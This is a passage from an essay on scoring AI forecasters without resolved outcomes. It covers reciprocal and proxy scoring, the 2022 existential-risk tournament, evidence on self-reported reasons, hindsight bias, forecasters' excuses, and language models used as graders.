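The weak point is the assumption that the forecasters will arrive at the same number. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were still far apart on the chance of extinction from AI after months of work. Predicting the other side's median required understanding how the other side thought, and working out the truth about AI would not have been enough. The three forecasters could also agree on a wrong number and still win the prize, for example if serious modelling led them to predict 500 million deaths and pandemics went on to kill 5 billion.

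Karger and colleagues also give a more general model, in which each forecaster studies the question and forms an estimate that is right on average but has some random error. More effort makes the error smaller. The forecaster tries to maximise

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where f is the forecast, θ is the true answer, f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, and C(e) is the cost of effort e. The number α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. The best forecast is a weighted average of the forecaster's best guess at the truth and best guess at what the others will say. Other people's estimates also centre on the truth, so the forecaster's own estimate is the best guess at both, and the forecaster reports it honestly. A bigger prize makes it worth working harder.

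This result needs α to be at least slightly above zero, because forecasters who didn't care about the truth at all could agree on an arbitrary number and do no work. The result also needs people's estimates to be right on average. If everyone's reading of the evidence is 10 points too low, they will report it honestly and win prizes for agreeing with each other despite the error.

### Four ways it can fail

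One danger is that forecasters expect the other group to be biased and adjust their answers to match. Karger and colleagues would prevent this by recruiting only people with strong records, whom nobody expects to be biased. Otherwise, Scott Alexander writes in the Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15*, good forecasters would correctly predict that weak forecasters will give a weak answer, and everyone would end up giving it.

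Forecasters might also ignore something they know because they doubt that the other group knows it. The proposed remedy is large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That calculation seems to understate the problem, because the prize depends on the other team's median, which would barely move unless the person who found the article convinced about half the team. In 2022, a forecaster who had realised how much Minerva's MATH result implied about later progress would have had to guess whether most of the other team had realised it too.

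Forecasters could be lazy, so Karger and colleagues suggest requiring visible contributions to team discussions and having outside judges grade rationales. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance. Using more than two teams and keeping them anonymous would make this harder. Alexander isn't sure that these measures would stop a dedicated cheater, but notes that people can probably cheat in any tournament.

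### A test on questions with answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested whether people forecast as well under reciprocal scoring as they do when the prize depends on what happens. They recruited people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed checks or gave impossible answers. Each person predicted ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each, they gave a middle estimate and four other points to show how uncertain they were.

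The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the Brier group, $100 prizes went to the five most accurate people. In the reciprocal group, the same prizes went to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery for the prizes, and its forecasts were not scored. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions.

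The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average, so more negative numbers mean better forecasts. (The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters pull its average up.)

| Group | People | Error of middle estimate | Error across all five points | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
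| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

The reciprocal and Brier groups were about equally accurate on the middle estimates (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. Across all five points, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03), and its advantage over the control group was about two-thirds of the Brier group's.

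This is good evidence that people forecast more carefully when someone will compare their answers with a respected panel's, but weaker evidence that they can work out what the panel thinks. Going by the group medians in the paper's appendix, the reciprocal group came closer than the Brier group to the superforecasters' middle estimate on only three of the ten questions, even though only the reciprocal group had a reason to match it. Participants may simply have tried to be accurate, as the researchers hoped. The questions were also easy in one respect, since each concerned the next four weeks and came with a link to past data. Forecasters of AI in 2100 have no such data.

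### A test on questions without answers

In the other study, 22 forecasters with excellent records, working in two separate teams, estimated in August 2020 how many Americans would die of Covid in 2020 and 2021. They also estimated deaths under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies, such as a national mask mandate. Nobody will ever know how many people would have died under a policy the government didn't adopt.

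Karger and colleagues told forecasters to assume that each policy took effect immediately and that everything else stayed the same. Otherwise, a forecaster who thinks masks save lives might still expect more deaths under a mandate, because governments are more likely to require masks when a pandemic is bad. Each person's bonus depended on how close their predictions came to the other team's median.

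The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. In the combined forecasts, the most effective single policy was a three-week stay-at-home order, expected to save about 27,500 lives that year, and the least effective was a $20 billion vaccine prize, expected to save none. The forecasters expected a mask mandate, free masks and a stay-at-home order to save 48,000 lives together, fewer than the 64,750 they expected from adding up the policies' separate effects, which makes sense because the policies would prevent some of the same infections.

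Agreement between the teams is only weak evidence that they were right. Later studies also found that banning large gatherings did little, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders than the forecasters' ranking suggested. Astral Codex Ten adds that forecasters could match the best published study just by finding it and reporting its results. Two teams that both did this would agree with each other.

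Two of the questions did have answers. The median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was about 379,000. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000, and the median forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. This large shared error didn't affect anyone's bonus, because the bonuses depended only on how well the forecasters predicted each other.

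Nineteen of them answered an anonymous survey afterwards. Twelve said they had always reported their true beliefs, and seven said they sometimes hadn't, though the differences averaged only 15%. Four of the 19 thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they knew something the other team didn't. Seven used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if they thought it inaccurate. So some of the problems Karger and colleagues had predicted did occur on a small scale, even in a group chosen for its skill.

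### How well proxy scores identify skilled forecasters

Atanasov and Himmelstein tested proxy scores on 515 people who worked alone in the Good Judgment Project's 2011 to 2015 tournament. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves and checked how well measures from one half predicted accuracy on the other. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation and includes tests that the forecasters took separately.

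| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | .74 |
| Proxy score, all forecasts | .60 |
| Proxy score, first forecast on each question | .52 |
| Size of a typical revision (smaller was better) | .45 |
| Number of revisions (more was better) | .32 |
| Intelligence tests | .27 |
| Test of political knowledge | .10 |
| Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise | .00 |

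Proxy scores, which can be calculated without knowing any outcomes, came closest to the forecasters' actual record. When Atanasov and Himmelstein combined the measures that need no outcomes in one regression, the proxy score on first forecasts got the most weight. The next most weight went to boldness, which is how far a first forecast was from giving every answer an equal chance. The best forecasters tended to start near the crowd and to be bolder than others who started equally close to it.

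They also describe a smaller study in which 175 people forecast 11 events. The correlation between proxy scores and accuracy was .66 on the same events and .44 on different ones. Proxy scores were slightly better at distinguishing among poor forecasters than among good ones.

Atanasov and Himmelstein couldn't test reciprocal scoring or Bayesian truth serum, because forecasters in the tournament hadn't predicted each other's answers. Karger and colleagues showed that reciprocal scoring motivates people about as well as an outcome-based prize, but not that people with good reciprocal scores are better forecasters. The high correlations for proxy scores also come from questions about geopolitics and economics, on which the crowd was usually fairly accurate. Where most of the crowd is wrong in the same direction, forecasters closer to it should be less accurate.

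### What these scores add to the search for luck

An intersubjective score doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. In the earlier invented example, a group that gave every AI milestone 60%, against the crowd's 30%, beat the crowd when progress was fast and lost to it when progress was slower. Its proxy score is (0.6 − 0.3)², or 0.09, in both cases. So excellent Brier scores during a fast period, combined with poor proxy scores, are a reason to look closely at a forecaster's rationales.

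Luck can still influence the choice of panel. Reciprocal scoring depends on a panel with a strong record, and if that record comes from predicting AI benchmarks during a period of fast progress, its members may be lucky optimists. Forecasters would then score well by predicting what lucky optimists think. Superforecasters who earned the title on geopolitical questions before 2016 avoid this problem, but they may know less about AI.

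Reciprocal scores also test whether forecasters have considered a rival group's view, which proxy scores don't. Someone who simply tends to forecast high may not know why others forecast low, and might guess that they are lower by about the same amount on every question. But the gap varied in the 2022 tournament, where experts gave the actual result about 2.2 times the superforecasters' probability on the QuALITY reading test and 3.7 times on the Mathematical Olympiad. An expert who understood the superforecasters' doubts might have predicted that they would be especially sceptical about the Olympiad. To test this understanding, it would be more useful to score how well people predict how the gap varies between questions than how well they predict its average size.

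There are two objections to relying on these scores. First, forecasters can often look up the crowd's opinion on a public site such as Metaculus and score well without understanding it. Second, forecasters can understand the other side and still be wrong. The sceptics and worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project could summarise each other's arguments well but still disagreed widely about the risk of catastrophe, so at least one group must be badly wrong.

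In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call intersubjective scores a "silver standard", with actual outcomes as the gold standard, and would trust them only where they reduce noise or bias or help predict measurable results. They also suggest pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one. Forecasters would then learn within days how well they had predicted the other team. As outcomes arrived, researchers could check whether the people who predicted others well had also predicted events well.

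### When the panel is wrong

Suppose a panel's median forecast for some AI milestone is 10%. Forecaster A says 40%, forecaster B says 12%, and AI reaches the milestone.

| | A (40%) | B (12%) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 0.09 | 0.0004 |
| Brier score, as AI reached the milestone | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Brier score if AI had not reached it | 0.16 | 0.01 |

B has a much better proxy score, but A has a much better Brier score. If the evidence supported a 10% chance, A was lucky, and the expected Brier scores are 0.18 for A and 0.09 for B. If it supported 40%, A had seen something the panel missed, and the expected scores are 0.24 for A and 0.32 for B. The expected scores are equal at 26%, halfway between the two forecasts. A single milestone can't show whether the right figure was above or below 26%, so anyone who ranks A and B by proxy score is assuming that the panel was about right.

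The Mathematical Olympiad shows how this can go wrong. Measured against the superforecasters' 2.3%, someone who said 30% would have had a proxy score of 0.077, and someone who said 3% would have had almost zero. Measured against the actual outcome, their Brier scores would have been 0.49 and 0.94. If the superforecasters shared a mistake, the proxy score would have rewarded people for making it too.

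Reciprocal scoring can be fairer to A if organisers ask for both A's own forecast and A's prediction of the panel's, as in Bayesian truth serum. A could then say, "I think 40%, but the panel will say 12%," and get the same reciprocal score as anyone else who predicted 12%. Karger and colleagues asked for only one number, so A would get the best score by submitting a guess at the panel's median, and nobody would learn that A believed 40%. Later researchers would then have no forecast to examine when judging whether A was insightful or lucky.

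Atanasov and Himmelstein discuss two other ways to deal with a mistaken crowd. One is surrogate scoring, which assumes the crowd is biased and uses a model of the bias to correct for it, so it can only be as good as the model. The other is the contribution score, which measures how much less accurate the crowd becomes when one person's forecasts are left out. If 19 equally skilled forecasters give the same number because they rely on the same information, and a twentieth gives a very different one, the twentieth may have the worst proxy score and still have the most to contribute. But contribution scores depend on outcomes, so in a period of fast AI progress they would reward an optimist in a cautious crowd, regardless of the optimist's reasoning.

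### The 2022 tournament

The organisers of the 2022 tournament measured how well participants predicted each other's views. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source of risk, including AI.

One interpretation is that these people were better judges, so their lower estimates deserve more trust. Proxy scores were strongly linked to accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, which gives this some support, although that finding concerns a different measure and much shorter-range questions.

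The other interpretation is that having low estimates made it easier to predict others. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and just over half of the participants were superforecasters, whose estimates were mostly low. As an invented example, suppose the median participant puts some risk at 1%, while one person puts it at 0.1% and another at 10%. Both guess that the median is midway, in ratio terms, between their own figure and the true median, so the first guesses 0.32% and the second 3.2%. Each guess is off by the same factor, but the second person's squared error in percentage points is ten times as large. If the organisers scored guesses this way, worried people would look worse at predicting others even if they understood them equally well.

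There is some evidence for the second interpretation. In the tournament, Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. They suspect that these participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when forecasts won't be tested soon. The same participants gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, so they did not simply forecast high on everything. However, people who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risks, which does look like a general tendency to see risks as high.

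A fairer test would compare how well each group predicted the other's median. If superforecasters did much better than experts, with errors measured as ratios, it would be harder to attribute the result to people assuming that others agree with them.

It would also help to know whether participants who predicted others well were more accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by 2025, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of those results doesn't compare the two skills. If these participants gave lower estimates because they were better judges in general, we would expect the most accurate participants to have given lower estimates too, and they didn't. This counts only slightly against the first interpretation, because accuracy on those questions is a poor measure of judgment. Forecasts of little or no change did well on most of them, and a noisy measure can hide a real correlation.

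## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Proxy and reciprocal scores need only the forecasters' numbers, but grading a rationale or checking its claims works only if the written reasons produced the forecast. People are often wrong about why they judged as they did, and some accurate judges can't give reasons at all.

### Experiments on self-reported reasons

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* reviewed dozens of earlier studies and described several of their own. In one, researchers posing as consumer surveyors asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and nearly everyone denied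 that it had mattered when asked directly.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked to explain a judgment apply common-sense theories about what usually causes such judgments, rather than looking back at their own thinking. These theories are right only when the real cause is also an obvious one. They found that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave.

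The reasons people give for their AI forecasts may not be the ones that produced them. Almost anyone would give "Companies are spending more on computing" as a reason for a high forecast, and someone who forecast high because all their friends did could write it sincerely. If a stranger who had seen only the number could have written the same rationale, a grader learns little from it about how the forecaster reached that number.

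In another of the studies, which is closer to forecasting, sixty students estimated how the average student would behave in three experiments. Some had first learned how one randomly chosen student behaved. This case strongly influenced their estimates for some experiments and had no influence on others, but they reported relying on it moderately every time. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also seem to have relied on a starting figure for their revenue forecasts more than their reasons suggest, and many gave only vague reasons.

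Organisers could test whether forecasters' stated reasons are the real ones. Suppose the AI Digest had given a random half of its respondents its own starting figure for Cybench, and the other half the US government's measurement, which was ten points higher. If the two halves had given the same reasons but forecast scores ten points apart, the starting figure would have affected their forecasts in a way their reasons didn't mention.

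### How far the evidence goes

Nisbett and Wilson admitted several weaknesses. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Those who named other reasons may have been partly right, since position may not have been the only cause. The subjects answered seconds or minutes after the event, so the studies don't rule out that people could report accurately if they paid attention to their thinking as it happened.

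Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of a related experiment found that its subjects had some access to theirs. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the article's legacy mixed because psychologists cited it constantly but nobody was continuing the research. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse a mental process with its causes. On this view, a shopper could correctly report comparing the stockings and choosing the last pair without knowing that its position had influenced the choice. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't help someone grading forecasters, who needs to know what caused their judgments.

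Some rationales contain a calculation, which a reader can check against the forecast. If a forecaster writes that training costs $10 million and that the cost will double twice, the forecast should be near $40 million. If it is $25 million, something else influenced it. But even a calculation is hard to reconstruct later, as Ajeya Cotra found when she tried to explain her own revenue forecast for 2025.

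### What forecasters leave out

The typical rationale in the Good Judgment Project was 35 words long, enough for one reason and perhaps a supporting fact. Many tournaments ask 30 or more questions, so even diligent forecasters can't properly explain every forecast. Participants in the 2022 tournament also wrote for their teams and competed to be persuasive. Someone writing to persuade will leave out an unconvincing reason, such as a hunch or a friend's confidence, even if it mattered most.

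Some forecasters write no rationale, and they may differ from those who do. Suppose that, of 100 people who forecast fast progress, 50 have a working model and 50 just tend to forecast high. If 40 of the first group write rationales and only 10 of the second do, graders will find a working model behind 80% of the rationales, though only 50% of the forecasters have one.

An argument can be sound even if it didn't produce the forecast, and readers who want to understand AI can learn from it. But they can't use it to judge whether to trust the same person's next forecast, which may have no good argument behind it.

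### Forecasters who are right but can't say why

Expert chicken-sexers can use very subtle cues to tell quickly and reliably whether a day-old chick is male or female. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they often claim to have no idea how they do it. They look at the chick's rear end and see the answer, and Horsey compares them with chess players who just see the next move. Some forecasters may have a similar skill, and grading them on their rationales would undervalue them.

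Philosophers disagree about whether such experts have knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the dispute as one about what makes a true belief more than luck. On the traditional view, it is more than luck if it is reasonable from the believer's own point of view, which usually means having evidence for it. On the rival view, reliabilism, it is more than luck if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The chicken-sexer passes the second test and seems to fail the first. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology*, the wider debate grew out of Gettier's cases, which showed that good reasons aren't enough for knowledge.

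The philosopher Robert Brandom imagines an expert who can tell by eye that a pottery fragment is Toltec, before she uses her microscope and chemicals. If she knows it is Toltec, then a person can have knowledge without being able to offer reasons. But Brandom thinks this can only be an exception, because people who could never recognise that they or anyone else were reliable would be more like thermometers than thinkers.

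Consider a forecaster who predicted AI benchmarks very well up to 2025 but whose only rationale was "AI keeps improving". A reliabilist would accept the poor rationale if the process behind the forecasts were reliable, but its reliability depends on how one describes it. The process is very reliable if described as "forecasting high on benchmarks in a fast period" but not if described as "forecasting high on new technology". Philosophers call this the generality problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in its coverage of reliabilism.

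To be convincing, a forecaster's record on AI must include some questions on which progress was slow. Suppose that 95% of the chicks at a hatchery one month happen to be female. A chicken-sexer who calls every chick female will be right 95% of the time, and the manager will discover the trick only when a mixed batch arrives. Similarly, a forecaster who always predicts fast progress will look accurate if progress was fast on every question.

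Chicken-sexers can also build up a record on thousands of chicks, while AI forecasters have a few dozen resolved questions, many of whose outcomes share causes. A guesser would answer 20 evenly balanced yes-or-no questions correctly about once in a million attempts. If shared causes mean those 20 questions amount to five independent tests, a guesser would get them all right once in 32 attempts.

A reader who knows this forecaster's good record has a reason to believe the next forecast on a similar question. Someone who requires reasons would still call the forecaster lucky, but that is a judgment about the forecaster, and they could use the forecast too. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters' accuracy in one season predicted their accuracy in the next better than Explanation Quality Markers did, which supports giving a good record more weight than a well-written rationale when the questions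 are alike.

A forecaster's ability to explain their forecasts matters more on unfamiliar questions. A chicken-sexer who can't say which cues they use can't tell whether the skill will work on ducklings. Similarly, if a forecaster gets several benchmark forecasts right but can't explain them, readers have little reason to trust that person's forecasts about human extinction. If the forecaster had explained that AI improves fastest where computers can check the answers, readers could at least judge whether that reasoning applies to extinction.

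### Hindsight bias

Graders have biases too. Outcome bias affects how good a decision seems, and hindsight bias affects how likely the outcome seems to have been. In his classic experiments on hindsight bias, first published in 1975 and reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read only the account. Others also read a last sentence giving one of four possible endings as the true one. For most of these students, the stated ending was false. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

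Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons using four stories. In every one, people who had been told an ending gave it a higher probability than those who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Students' beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts seemed important to them. They read that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, they rated this fact's relevance 5.78 if they thought the British had won, 4.11 if they thought the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 if they didn't know who had won.

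Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they didn't know the ending. Knowing it still raised their estimate of its probability by 9.2 points, which was not significantly less than before. In a third, 94 students guessed how people who didn't know the ending had answered, and the increase was 8.7 points. In another study, people estimated the probabilities of various events before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events that happened.

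Attempts to replicate the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online list of replications, records one success, with 890 people and an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and two failures. But Roese and Vohs (2012) cite research on hindsight bias in many other settings, including auditing, business start-ups and public policy, so the two failures are not a strong reason to doubt that the bias exists.

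A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for AI. On average, Fischhoff's students roughly doubled the odds of an ending when they learned that it had happened. Suppose a grader would have agreed in 2022 with the superforecasters' 9.3% for the actual MATH result. Doubling the odds gives about 17%, which is closer to the experts' 21.4%, so the grader would now think the experts had read the evidence better.

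Some of the change may be legitimate. Fischhoff accepts, and Bronfman and Hedden also argue, that people can learn from an outcome what the evidence really implied. But Fischhoff's students had mostly been told false endings, and couldn't set them aside when he asked. Graders who can't separate what they have learned from what was clear at the time will be unfair to forecasters, and may also expect too few surprises in future. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the danger that people who see no surprises in the past will meet many later.

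### Excuses from losers and winners

Forecasters also reinterpret results. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* catalogued the defences that experts used when events proved them wrong. Experts said that their timing was off, that it was a close call or that they had bad luck, according to a summary by the investment research firm CXO Advisory. In 1988, Tetlock asked specialists whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1993. Some who expected it to survive later said they were almost right, because the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev could have saved it, according to Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*. Experts who correctly predicted events very rarely admitted that they had been almost wrong.

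These defences let experts with more reason to be surprised keep nearly as much confidence in their theories as the others did. Some also said such things can't be predicted, though they had given high probabilities themselves.

Forecasters who were wrong can also claim that those who were right were lucky. That may be true of the people who forecast fast AI progress, but forecasters who expected slow progress have an obvious motive to believe it. A fair reviewer will therefore consider each excuse for both sides and ask both for the same evidence.

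| Excuse for a wrong forecast | The same doubt about a correct one | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The timing was slightly off | It met the deadline by very little | The gap between the event and the deadline |
| It almost happened | It almost didn't happen | A specific event that could have changed the result |
| An unforeseeable event spoiled it | An unforeseeable event rescued it | What was public when the forecast was made |
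| Nobody can predict such things | Then success isn't a sign of skill | Whether the forecaster's original probabilities were cautious |

Minerva's MATH result came out on the day of Steinhardt's deadline, so a short delay could have changed which forecasts succeeded. A reviewer who forgives forecasts that missed by up to six months should also question those that succeeded by less than six months.

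How reviewers question forecasters may affect whether winners admit to close calls. In *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, Markman and Tetlock had 51 students choose stocks in a simulated competition. They told some students that they would have to justify how they chose, and others that an interviewer would discuss how well they did. Those who expected to justify their choices were less satisfied with decisions that had narrowly won and later invested less in those stocks, but they were more satisfied with decisions that had narrowly lost. So asking forecasters to explain their reasoning might make winners more modest, but it might also make losers more comfortable with having been "almost right". The study was small, and the students were only playing investors.

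### Safeguards and their costs

Forecasters can submit their reasons with their forecasts and seal them, so that nobody can read or change the reasons until the question resolves. This prevents forecasters from rewriting their reasons afterwards, copying each other or arguing to win a debate. It also prevents anyone from correcting a mistake in the meantime, as titotal did with the published *AI 2027* timelines model. As a compromise, forecasters can seal a private first version, then publish and discuss a second. But sealing only preserves what forecasters wrote, and they may have been wrong about their reasons from the start.

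Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that organisers should hide outcomes from graders, because telling graders to disregard them doesn't work. Organisers should also hide whether the writer was an expert or a superforecaster, since a grader may favour one group. But someone then has to remove names, affiliations and revealing phrases, and may remove part of the argument too. Outcomes are also hard to hide. Most people qualified to judge an argument about AI benchmarks already know that the scores rose quickly, though fewer will know how much carbon dioxide machines captured in 2024.

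Organisers can have more than one person grade each rationale and report how often the graders agree. A high agreement rate can be misleading, because two graders who each call 90% of claims sound, at random, will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). In the Good Judgment Project, the average correlation between two readers' ratings was .33. By the standard formula, the average rating from five such readers would have a correlation of about .71 with the average from another five, but organisers would have to pay for five times as much reading. Adding graders reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias they share. For example, graders may agree because they all know that AI improved quickly.

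Forecasters can list in advance the measurable claims their forecast depends on, much as participants in the 2023 project named their cruxes. Graders then can't choose whichever claims suit the result. However, forecasters may pick claims that would hold whatever happened, and a fixed list leaves out causes nobody had thought of, such as a new training method. Making the list also takes time that forecasters could spend on the forecast itself.

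### Language models as graders

A language model used to grade rationales may have been trained on text that reveals the outcome, even if researchers leave the outcome out of its instructions. If its training cutoff, the date when that text ends, is late in 2025, the text probably includes news of AI's gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad, benchmark scores, and articles about which forecasters had been right. Removing dates from a rationale may not hide when it was written, because a mention of PaLM or Chinchilla as a leading model places it in 2022.

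Fischhoff gave his students the same instruction to disregard what happened, and researchers would have to test whether models follow it any better. They could give the model false outcomes for obscure questions and see whether its grades change. They could also ask it how each question turned out and discard any it answers correctly. That wouldn't be enough for forecasts of AI, because a model could favour optimistic rationales just from having learned that AI improved faster than people expected, without knowing any particular score.

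It is safer to use a model whose training ended before the questions resolved, as Karvetski and colleagues did with GPT-4o on questions from 2025. For the 2022 tournament, that means a model from about 2022, which would judge arguments much worse than current models do. Later training and web search can also give a model information from after its stated cutoff. For forecasts about 2030, researchers can avoid these problems by having current models grade the rationales now and storing the grades, but they will have to wait years to learn whether the grades predicted accuracy.
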